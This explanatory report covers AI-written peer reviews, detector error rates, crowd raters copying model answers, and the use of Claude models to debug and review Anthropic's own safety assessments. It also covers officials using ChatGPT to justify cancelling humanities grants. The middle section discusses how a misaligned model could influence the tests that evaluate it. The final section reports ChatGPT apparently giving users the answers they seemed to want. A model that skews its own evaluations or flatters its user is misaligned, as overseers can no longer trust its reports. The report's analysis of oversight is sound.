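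These estimates cover the first year after ChatGPT's release and are now dated. The estimated share of substantially AI-modified sentences in reviews was 10.6% for ICLR 2024, 9.1% for NeurIPS 2023, 6.5% for the robotics conference CoRL and 16.9% for the language-technology conference EMNLP. Reviews for 15 Nature journals showed no significant sign of ChatGPT use. Estimated use was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and among reviewers who had little confidence in their assessment or seldom replied to authors. Repeating the analysis today would require measuring the word use of current models, which may differ a good deal from ChatGPT's in 2023.

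The method estimates how much of the text AI wrote, not how many reviewers used it, and it can't identify who broke the rules. A share of 10% could mean that one reviewer in ten had AI write the entire review or that every reviewer had AI write a tenth of theirs.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Later studies consistently find that use has grown quickly, but their estimates of how common it is differ. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a classifier on reviews from 2021 and on imitations written by a single model, DeepSeek. The classifier labeled 0.1% of sampled ICLR reviews as AI-generated in 2022, 7.3% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025. At the journal Nature Communications, the figure rose from zero in 2022 to 1.7% in 2024 and 12.3% in 2025. The 2025 figure for the journal is based on only 406 reviews, 50 of which were labeled AI-generated,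 so sampling error alone gives a range of about 9% to 16%. Still, it suggests that the absence of AI text Liang and colleagues found in Nature journals did not last.

Two other groups studied ICLR mainly to measure effects on scores, but they also estimated how common AI use was. Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, ran the commercial detector GPTZero on the 2024 reviews. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, applied the word-mixture method to individual reviews and counted those with more than 15% of their text attributed to a model.

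The widest disagreement concerns ICLR 2026. Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) built Sem-Detect, which compares a review's points and wording with those of three AI-written reviews of the same paper. Different models tend to raise the same points about a paper, while human reviewers raise more varied ones. If a person supplied the points and a model only polished the wording, the points should still look human. Duarte and colleagues ran Sem-Detect and Pangram's EditLens on the reviews of about 600 randomly chosen papers.

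| Reviews | Study | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | Liang and colleagues | Sentences substantially modified by AI | 10.6% |
| ICLR 2024 | Russo Latona and colleagues | Reviews written with AI assistance | 15.8% |
| ICLR 2024 | Shen and Wang | Reviews classed as AI-generated | 7.3% |
| ICLR 2025 | Shen and Wang | Reviews classed as AI-generated | 20.0% |
| ICLR 2025 | Sharma and colleagues | Reviews with over 15% AI text | 26.7% |
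| Nature Communications 2025 | Shen and Wang | Reviews classed as AI-generated | 12.3% |
| ICLR 2026 | Emi | Reviews classed as fully AI-generated | 21% |
| ICLR 2026, sample | Duarte and colleagues, using EditLens | Reviews classed as AI-generated | 24% |
| ICLR 2026, sample | Duarte and colleagues, using Sem-Detect | Reviews classed as AI-generated | 5% |

The two detectors in the last rows classified the same reviews, so differences between conferences or years can't explain the gap between their results. The gap is mostly in the middle category, human reviews that a model has refined. EditLens put 32% of the reviews there, and Sem-Detect put 61%. EditLens classified 44% as human, and Sem-Detect classified 34% as human.

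Nobody knows how many of these reviews AI wrote, and Duarte and colleagues don't claim that their figure is correct. When Sem-Detect was tested on reviews from models and prompts that were not in its training data, it caught only about 65% of the AI-written ones. If it also missed a third of them at ICLR, the true share would be nearer 8% than 5%. In testing, it also wrongly placed 35% of purely human reviews in the middle category.

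The gap between 8% and 24% is still large, and much of it may come from reviewers who noted their own points and had a model write them up. EditLens responds to how much of the wording a model produced, so it would class such a review as AI-generated. Sem-Detect also takes into account where the points came from, and may class the same review as refined. The higher figure is therefore more useful for estimating how many reviewers delegated their writing, and the lower one for estimating how many delegated their judgment.

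### A test of five detectors

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, using reviews whose origin they knew. They took 3,499 human reviews of conference papers from 2013 to 2017 and used seven models to produce reviews that delegated different amounts of the work to AI. Some models wrote a review from the paper alone. Others expanded key points taken from a human review, or polished a human review without seeing the paper. The full collection has 50,156 reviews, including some disguised to evade detection.

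The researchers tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, and three free ones on it. The table shows how often the two commercial detectors and the best free one, Fast-DetectGPT, labeled a review as AI-generated in the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts.

| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person wrote it unaided | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
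| Person wrote it, model polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Model expanded a person's points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| Model wrote it from the paper | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |

The commercial detectors are good at telling fully human reviews from fully AI-written ones, the task their makers usually advertise. In the third row's reviews, though, a model expanded a person's points from an average of 163 words to 679, and Pangram classified nearly all of these reviews as AI-generated and only 5.8% as mixed. Its 21% estimate for ICLR therefore probably includes many reviews by people who had formed their own opinions, which is why Saha and colleagues think it may overstate how many reviews were fully AI-generated.

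The second row matters most to anyone accused of breaking a rule, because it covers reviewers who only used a model to polish their text, which many conferences and publishers allow. About 3% of them would still face an accusation. The rate also depended on which model they used, though a reviewer has no way of knowing this when choosing one. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen.

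Detectors can also flag honest reviewers who are careless or overly cautious. When Saha and colleagues asked a model to polish human reviews, it often added new criticisms if they attached the paper or didn't tell it to preserve the content. Pangram classed about a fifth of the reviews polished in these ways as AI-generated. The researchers also tried a commercial "humanizer", which rewrites AI text to look human. It reduced the share of AI-written reviews that Pangram classed as AI-generated from 100% to 45%, although Pangram classed most of the rest as mixed. But when they used it on human reviews that a model had only polished, the share that GPTZero wrongly flagged rose from 3% to 66%.

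Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences can't currently enforce a rule that allows only polishing. A total ban is easier to enforce, but not by much if many reviewers only polish, since Pangram classed 75% of the polished reviews as human. One of the researchers, Nihar Shah, also led the hidden-phrase test at ICML, so he has an interest in an alternative to detectors. But the data are public, and later results are consistent with theirs. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested three new detectors on the same collection in October. When allowed to flag up to 5% of the polished reviews, the best detector caught 92% of the AI-written ones. Detection fell sharply as the researchers tightened the threshold to avoid flagging any polished reviews.

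Results for the same detector can vary greatly between studies. For *Gen-Review* (2025), Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues had a ChatGPT-based tool write about 81,000 reviews of ICLR papers and found that the free detector Binoculars could identify them. In the harder part of their test, Saha and colleagues found that Binoculars caught only 22% of the reviews that models wrote from the paper alone. They used several newer models and set the detector strictly enough to flag no human reviews in a calibration set. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) found that free detectors often catch more AI-written reviews only by falsely flagging more human ones.

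### How many innocent reviewers a small error rate accuses

A detector with a low false positive rate, the share of human-written texts it wrongly labels as AI-written, can still flag many honest reviewers at a large conference. With 90,000 reviews and a false positive rate of 0.5%, it would flag 450 reviews even if every reviewer followed the rules. If each reviewer wrote four reviews and the errors fell at random, this would mean accusing about 450 of 22,500 honest reviewers, or one in fifty.

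An accusation is more likely to be correct when more reviewers have broken the rule. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the detector catches 95% of the reviews that break it.

| Share of the 90,000 reviews that broke the rule | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17,100 | 360 | 2% |
| 1% | 855 | 446 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 86 | 450 | 84% |

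A flag is strong evidence if a fifth of the reviews break the rule, but if only one in a thousand does, most of the people accused are innocent, even though the detector is just as accurate. A successful deterrent therefore makes each remaining accusation less trustworthy. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) makes the same point with an example of 20,000 submissions and a detector that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest authors. When 1% of authors break the rule, the detector flags 160 of them and 198 honest authors.

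Legitimate polishing with AI adds to the false accusations. If reviewers polished 30,000 of the 90,000 reviews this way and the detector wrongly flagged 3.1% of them, as Pangram did in the test, those reviews alone would produce 930 false accusations. The errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia cite evidence that detectors more often misclassify text by people writing in a second language, who also have the most reason to polish with a model.

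They add that even a perfect detector couldn't establish whether a reviewer followed the rules, because conferences regulate what a reviewer does and a detector estimates who produced the words. A reviewer who pastes a confidential paper into a public chatbot for help, then writes the review unaided, has broken most conferences' rules, but the review won't be flagged. A review is more likely to be flagged if its author wrote a full assessment and had a model correct the English, which the rules usually allow. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia recommend that conferences decide in advance how many false accusations they will tolerate and give accused reviewers a way to respond. They also favor supplying reviewers with an approved model that keeps a log. NeurIPS already restricts reviewers to a model it has approved, and allows its use only on certain papers. A log can directly record how a reviewer used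 the approved model, which a detector can only estimate from the text, but it can't show what the reviewer did elsewhere.

### Effects on scores and acceptance

Language models reviewing papers without human guidance tend to give higher scores than human reviewers do. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review a sample of ICLR 2025 papers, and it gave almost all of them a 6 or 7 out of 10, regardless of what human reviewers thought of them. Its scores averaged 1.6 points above the human ones for papers written without much AI help, and 2.2 points above for papers written with it. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* also found that AI-generated reviews had higher scores and comments that were less specific to the paper. In the *Gen-Review* data, the AI ratings matched the conference's decisions only for accepted papers.

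Real reviewers who use models are much less generous than this. Russo Latona and colleagues compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same ICLR 2024 papers and found that the AI-assisted scores averaged 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time.

To see whether this changed decisions, the researchers matched each paper that had received exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had received none. Both papers had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores were identical. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, or 4.9 points among borderline papers. Almost half of all submissions had at least one review that GPTZero classed as AI-assisted, so it was partly luck which papers got this advantage, hence the "lottery" in the study's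 title.

Russo Latona and colleagues present these as causal effects, but the evidence doesn't fully support that. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that AI users got better papers, but not that they were more lenient to begin with, since nobody randomly assigned reviewers to use a model. Liang and colleagues found more AI text from reviewers with low confidence, and an unsure reviewer may hesitate to reject a paper with or without a model's help. GPTZero's labels also don't distinguish reviewers who polished their text from those who delegated everything. The randomized trial at ICML doesn't establish whether the effects are causal, because neither of its rules allowed AI-written reviews.

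Sharma and colleagues found no clear evidence that AI-assisted reviewers favor AI-assisted papers. In the raw ICLR data for 2024 and 2025, scores in AI-assisted reviews were higher than those in human reviews by 0.25 points for ordinary papers and 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers. When the researchers compared only reviews of the same paper, the extra advantage for AI-assisted papers fell from 0.38 points to about 0.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

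The researchers attribute the original pattern to the quality of the papers. AI-assisted reviewers were lenient toward weak papers in general, by 0.4 to 0.5 points, but hardly at all toward strong ones. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest-rated group and 2.2% of the highest, so they benefited more from a leniency that had nothing to do with whether AI helped write them. This is a good argument against favoritism toward AI-assisted papers, but it doesn't show whether the model caused the leniency. The main analysis relies on the strong assumption that, among papers in the same field and with the same AI status, whether a reviewer used a model is unrelated to how that reviewer would have scored the paper anyway.

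Their results also help assess a claim by Emi. Pangram found that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores. Emi concludes that reviewers were using AI to judge the papers as well as to write the reviews, since polishing the writing alone shouldn't change a score. But if every AI-assisted reviewer had adopted the model's score, the gap should have been nearer the 1.6 points that GPT-4o produced by itself than the quarter of a point in the real reviews. A quarter-point gap would appear if about 15% of AI-assisted reviewers had copied the model's score and the rest had scored as usual. It would also appear if most had moved their scores slightly toward the model's, and average scores can't distinguish these two explanations.

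Many area chairs at ICLR 2025 probably made their own decision about a paper and had AI write the reasons for it. Sharma and colleagues found substantial AI text in about 49% of the conference's meta-reviews, in which area chairs justify a recommendation to accept or reject. At the same reviewer scores, papers whose meta-reviews contained AI text had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. But when the researchers had GPT-4o write meta-reviews for 230 papers, it recommended accepting only 19% of them, while the conference had accepted 47%. If area chairs had been following a model like this one, those who used AI should have recommended acceptance less often than the rest.

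### Bans in grant review

Research funders also rely on expert reviews, and some have banned reviewers from using generative AI. In June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health prohibited its reviewers from using it to analyze grant applications or write critiques. The agency's main concern was confidentiality, because a reviewer who gives an application to an outside service discloses someone's unpublished ideas.

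The Australian Research Council followed in July, after applicants complained that some of their assessments looked as if ChatGPT had written them. One included the words "Regenerate response", a button label on ChatGPT's page at the time, which the assessor had evidently copied along with the text. Funders generally don't publish their reviews, so outsiders can't screen them as Pangram screened ICLR's, and a breach may be discovered only if the applicant notices a slip like this one.

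## People who grade AI models, and developers' own safety reports

Many people are paid to judge the output of AI models, and developers rely on their judgments both to train models and to evaluate them. Outsiders rarely see these judgments, so nobody is likely to spot leftover chatbot text in them, such as "Regenerate response".

Typically, a rater reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one, sometimes adding a written reason. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer uses many such choices to train a second model to predict which reply people would prefer, then trains the language model to write replies that the second model scores highly. Researchers also pay people to label text by topic or tone, and treat the majority's labels as the correct answers when they test a model.

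Anthropic used RLHF to train its Claude Opus 4.6 model, according to the model's system card (February 2026), the document in which a developer describes how it trained and tested a new model. Anthropic hires workers through outside platforms to choose between replies, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people with access to the company's feedback platforms generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

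Models can grade replies, and Anthropic also used feedback from AI to train Opus 4.6. But the usual way to check whether a model grades well is to compare its grades with people's. If a rater asks a model for the answer, that comparison no longer includes an independent human judgment. If the rater asks the model being tested, that model supplies both the answer and the standard for marking it.

Suppose a model agrees with careful raters on 70% of comparisons. If 30% of the ratings instead come from people who ask that same model and submit its choices, measured agreement rises to 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 70%, or 79%, even though the model hasn't improved. A developer who trains the model on these ratings also reinforces its existing preferences.

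### Crowd workers who use models

Researchers found evidence of the practice within months of ChatGPT's release. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarize abstracts. They estimated that 30% to 40% of the workers used a language model, according to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026). Models were already good at summarizing, so the estimate was not a reliable guide to crowd work in general. The paper also cites a later finding that 34% of participants on Prolific, a similar platform, admitted using models for open-ended questions.

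Their own survey, which ran from August 2025 to March 2026, drew responses from 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of these, 100 had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 58 of them to evaluate model output. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed workers using language models. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had, which suggests that less experienced researchers miss some cases. These are shares of researchers, not of workers, so they don't show whether the practice has grown since 2023.

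The researchers' grounds for suspicion were often weak. Twenty-eight of the 44 cited a style that sounded like AI, and 28 cited unusually fast completion. Only five had used a text detector, while nine had workers volunteer that they had used a model. Almost all the researchers had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions, most often a warning or an attention check. Ten had disabled copying and pasting. Of the ten who had expected the problem but taken no precautions, half didn't know what to do.

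Twenty-five researchers excluded the suspect answers, but six kept them without any special treatment. Seventeen rejected workers' submissions and seven withheld payment, while 13 took no action. A worker can therefore lose pay because an answer sounded too fluent, or have a model's answer accepted as a human one, depending on who commissioned the task.

Nine of the survey's respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of it, which the instructions did not forbid. Velutharambath and colleagues also used a model to sort respondents' comments into themes, but only after two of them had identified 26 themes without it. The model added two more. Having their own list also let them see that the model had split many single themes into near-duplicates.

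### What happens when people see the model's answer first

Raters can lose independence even when they use a model openly. Many research tools now show people a model's suggested labels and ask them to approve or correct each one. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this arrangement in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers.

The main task used 200 quotations from small-group conversations in New York about vaccines and community resources during the COVID-19 pandemic. Workers decided which of 20 labels, such as mistrust or the influence of family and friends, applied to each quotation. Five people labeled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw suggestions from GPT-4, one as a plain list, one as a list labeled as coming from AI, and one as highlighted choices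 on the form.

| Result | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score against the people's labels (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per quotation | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its apparent improvement came entirely from the people who marked it. For one label, about trust in community organizations, its score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

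The suggestions also changed what a reader would learn from the conversations. Without suggestions, workers found four quotations in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data. With the plain list of suggestions, they found 19, and reliance on data went from the rarest personal motive to one of the most common.

GPT-4's suggestions may often have been right and helped inexperienced workers see things they had missed. The experiment can't rule this out, because the labels are open to interpretation and even unassisted workers often disagreed. But Schroeder and colleagues repeated the test with suggestions from another model, Llama, whose F1 score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models' labels matched each other much less closely, with a score of 0.62. If both groups of workers had been converging on the truth, they should not have moved so far toward two different sets of answers.

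Using an unrelated model is only a partial safeguard. Llama scored 0.44 against unassisted people but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, so a rater who secretly consults GPT-4 while grading Llama would still make Llama look better than it is.

The workers showed no obvious signs of carelessness. They did no worse on questions that tested basic understanding, felt more confident, and took longer than the control group, although part of the extra time went on rating the suggestions. A researcher checking the labels might even be reassured, because a common test of label quality is how often people agree. People who see the same suggestions will agree more often, but their judgments are no longer independent.

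The experiment used crowd workers, a deliberately ambiguous task and models now several generations old. Experts might resist suggestions better, which Schroeder and colleagues recommend testing. Current models would probably make fewer poor suggestions, but people would then get less practice at rejecting them.

### Exposing copied labels without knowing the right answers

Multiple-choice labels contain no prose for a text detector to examine. Researchers usually can't check the labels for accuracy either, because in most rating tasks nobody knows the right answers. Peer prediction doesn't require known answers, because it scores each worker on how well their answers predict other workers' answers. Its ordinary form fails when workers use language models, because two people who copy from the same model agree perfectly.

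Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapted the method. The researcher first has a model answer the questions, then groups them by the model's answer. Within each group, a pair of workers earns a bonus for agreeing on the same question and a penalty for agreeing when their answers come from two different questions. For questions with two possible answers, the expected score is:

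P(agree on the same question) − P(agree across different questions)

Suppose graders must decide whether reply A or reply B is better in 20 cases. A model picks A in ten and B in ten. Ana and Ben judge for themselves. In each group of ten, each sides with the model six times, and they agree with each other eight times. Cara and Dev copy all the model's answers.

If the researcher ignores the model's answers and scores all 20 questions together, Ana and Ben agree on 80% of them. Each picks A half the time, so their answers to different questions would match 50% of the time. Subtracting that from 80% gives a score of 0.30. Cara and Dev, the copiers, agree on 100% and have the same 50% baseline, so they score higher, at 0.50.

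Scoring within each group reverses this.

| Pair | Agree on the same question | Agree across different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben, both careful | 80% | 52% | 0.28 |
| Cara and Dev, both copying | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Cara and Ben, one copying | 60% | 60% | 0 |

In the group where the model picked A, Ana and Ben each choose A 60% of the time. If the researcher compared Ana's answer to one question in the group with Ben's answer to another, they would match 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Ana and Ben agree more often than this on the same question because both notice something about it that the model's answer doesn't capture. Cara always gives the same answer within a group, so her rate of agreement with Ben is the same whether the researcher compares their answers to the same question or to different ones.

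The method can reward careful people only where their judgments differ from the model's. If Ana and Ben had given the model's answer to every question, they would also have scored zero, and the researcher could not have told them from the copiers. As models come to match human judgments more closely, honest workers will have fewer chances to distinguish themselves. The score also covers all of a worker's answers together, so it can't show which ones the worker copied.

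Workers may also use a different model from the researcher's. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two sets of subjective labels with five models. When the worker and the researcher used the same model, people's answers still had more in common with one another than the model's answers did. But grouping the questions usually left some correlation between separate runs of a model, so workers who copy a model's answers may score slightly above zero.

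They therefore consider the method suitable for catching people who answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest. Someone who forms a view of each question and then adjusts it to the model's answer is much harder to catch. Schroeder's annotators did something like this, without intending to cheat.

### Developers that use a model to test itself

When a developer releases a model, its staff run tests and explain in writing why the results justify the release. Models now help with both. The best evidence of this comes from Anthropic. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critic's post on the forum LessWrong, credits the company with being more transparent than any other leading developer. Other developers may also use models this way without reporting it.

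In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic discloses that it used the model extensively, through its coding agent Claude Code, to debug the software that was testing the model, analyze the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic warns that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer did not intend, could influence the tests meant to measure it. It adds that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

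Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It thought its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals. The second reason is partly circular, because Anthropic's search for such goals relied in part on an evaluation process the model had helped to repair.

People still made the release decision. Specialist teams wrote a report on the model's dangerous capabilities, and a separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticized it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then decided which safeguards the model required. The company also consulted outside experts. All of these people could catch a weak argument, but they would have had more trouble spotting a fault in the test software from a written report.

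The software mattered less to the part of the decision about whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher. The model had exceeded most of the automated thresholds Anthropic used to rule this out, so the company relied mainly on its staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could do that job.

Two months later, Anthropic went further and had a model review the written assessment. The blog post *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026) quotes the relevant section of the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had decided not to make generally available, read a nearly final draft of the section on Opus 4.7's alignment and had access to relevant internal Slack discussions. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented those discussions or left out important concerns.

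Mythos Preview called the section "a fair summary" but wrote that some of the opening bullet points were milder than the detailed findings. It also pointed out that staff had assembled the assessment "under real time pressure" and would have liked more time to resolve some open questions, and that they had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. Anthropic printed the review in full. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published in May, has a section with the same title, "Claude's review of this assessment".

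Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a similar review, this time by Claude Mythos 5. The report's misalignment assessment mainly concerned Mythos 5 and one other model, so Mythos 5 was reviewing an assessment of itself. According to The Next Web, it had access to Slack channels, internal documents and the company's code, and finished in 24 minutes. The review began with a disclosure that a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models.

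The review was favorable overall but made three criticisms. One section was more reassuring than the full record supported. The report relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, but that mechanism had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data. And Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Mythos 5 considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published a more abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that the first two would have deserved more detail with more time. It published the report without making those changes.

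### The case for the practice, and the case against it

These reviews showed readers weaknesses that the main assessments had played down. The August review also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the official risk level from "very low" to "low". Few human reviewers could compare a long report with months of internal messages in under half an hour.

Some checks are only possible with a model. The contractors' 133 million exchanges had bypassed the filters that Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons, and no team could have read them all. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This provided a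 human check on the flags, but it couldn't reveal what Sonnet 5 had missed.

Anthropic also has Claude assess its own conversations with users. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each reply, asking Claude to state whether the conversation involves potential harm, how urgently a person should review it and, in one sentence, why. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger automated classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The method takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. Since June 2026, it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

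That is good evidence that self-assessment is useful as an extra layer, but weaker evidence that it is accurate, because the 78% measures agreement with another automated system rather than with people. The method is also meant to detect misuse by the user, and a model that reliably reports a criminal's request might still fail to report its own faults.

Critics of using AI to evaluate AI models worry most about errors the models share. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* argues that Anthropic acknowledged but did not resolve the circularity in testing Opus 4.6. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the evaluating models come mostly from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

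Anthropic has tested whether its models rate a transcript more favorably when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, the effect was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and larger for the older Haiku 4.5. This is reassuring about favoritism, but it doesn't resolve the critics' concerns, because even an impartial model can overlook a mistake that it would have made itself.

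The August report shows that the reviewing model also has no power over the outcome. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, credits Anthropic for disclosing so much but argues that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". He wants independent evaluators with real authority.

People outside the company also reviewed the August assessment of misalignment, but with less access than Mythos 5 had. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. They relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, without the Slack messages and code that Mythos 5 could search. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact their review, but it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions.

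Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They had access only to the report, so they could judge whether its argument was sound but not whether it left out something staff had discussed. Readers had to rely on Mythos 5 for that. After an announcement by Anthropic about independent evaluators, the reviewers expect different terms for future reviews.

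## The humanities grants cancelled with reasons from ChatGPT

Anthropic told its readers when a Claude model had reviewed its reports. By contrast, two US officials who used ChatGPT in the spring of 2025 to produce reasons for cancelling grants did not even tell the agency head whose name went on the notices. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, archives, museums and public programs. In the first three days of April, the NEH ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million in total.

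Scholarly associations and individual grantees sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon reconstructed what had happened from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

### How the agency normally decides

NEH's chair may not approve or reject an application before hearing from the National Council on the Humanities, a panel of 26 private citizens whom the president appoints for their knowledge of the field. The chair may skip this step for small grants or if the Council takes too long. Outside experts and NEH staff assess applications before they reach the Council. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that chairs follow the Council's advice more than 90% of the time because they trust the earlier review.

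A chair who agrees that often may be doing little independent thinking. Still, the reasons on file come from people who have read the application and know the subject.

NEH almost never took back a grant it had awarded. Wolfson could recall only "a couple" of terminations from his about two decades there, and the ones he remembered involved grantees who had broken the terms of their awards.

### Staff ratings, keywords and a prompt

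In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with subjects including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), "environmental justice" and "gender ideology". NEH staff made an inventory of the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection with these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. This review did not end any grants.

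On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's executive office, met NEH's leaders. Neither had previous experience in government, administering grants or judging work in the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On 13 March, Wolfson sent them the staff's ratings.

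Fox then looked for more grants to end among those the staff had rated not applicable, and used ChatGPT to find reasons. He submitted 1,162 grant descriptions, according to *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*, a page where the American Historical Association, one of the plaintiffs, lists the exhibits. He used the same four-sentence prompt for each description.

| Sentence in the prompt | Likely effect on the answer |
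|---|---|
| "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" | Sets a very low bar, with no definition of DEI |
| "Respond factually in less than 120 characters." | Leaves room for about 20 words, too few for evidence or doubt |
| "Begin with 'Yes.' or 'No.' followed by a brief explanation." | Puts the verdict before the reason |
| "Do not use 'this initiative' or 'this description' in your response." | Changes only the style |

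A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so unless it works through the question before replying, an explanation that comes after "Yes" can't have influenced that answer and can only be made to fit it. An overseer who decides first and then asks a model for matching reasons creates a similar problem, but has at least made the decision.

Fox testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood DEI. He wanted it "to highlight why [a] grant may relate to DEI", and he didn't ask for reasons why a grant might not. He gave it only the short description from NEH's spreadsheet. Cavanaugh confirmed that he and Fox never consulted the applications, the experts' assessments or the projects' websites.

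ChatGPT did not always follow the instructions, and nobody seems to have edited its answers. Its answer about a history of plastics in American cities opens with "This description" and is nearly 180 characters long.

### What ChatGPT wrote

Two grants for programs about veterans come close to a controlled comparison. The WWII Chinese American GI Project planned discussions about Chinese Americans who had served in wars from the Second World War to Afghanistan. ChatGPT answered "Yes", on the grounds that the discussions would recognize the contributions and experiences of Chinese American veterans. The other project would have brought together veterans, serving soldiers and residents of West Texas to discuss writing about the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. ChatGPT answered "No", because the project "focuses on veterans".

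Little in the two reasons besides the veterans' ethnicity explains why the answers differed. Someone deciding the cases personally might have hesitated to write that down, but ChatGPT did so in one sentence, and Fox kept it.

In other cases, it is hard to see what the reason has to do with DEI at all.

| Project | Reason for classing it as DEI |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
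| A complete edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| Digitizing tapes of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| A reading and discussion program on philosophy and literature in Texas | It lets people exchange ideas and develop critical thinking |

McMahon picked these examples because they were absurd, so they don't show how often ChatGPT's answers were wrong. Nobody could calculate that without first defining DEI, which Fox had not done. The testimony of Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, is a better indication. He had no objection in principle to ending DEI grants, but when lawyers showed him some of the reasons, he rejected several under oath. One was for a project to digitize African American newspapers from California. Another was for a medical library's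 plan to digitize "flap books", old volumes with movable paper parts, so that readers could still lift the flaps. ChatGPT's reason was that this promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts", which McDonald said mischaracterized the grant.

McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests which answer its user wanted, and gave it. This is a reasonable guess, since language models tend to agree with their users. But ChatGPT sometimes answered "No", as it did for the West Texas project, and the wording of the question may be enough to explain its other answers, because almost any humanities project relates in some way to culture, history or identity.

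### Who read the reasons, and who signed

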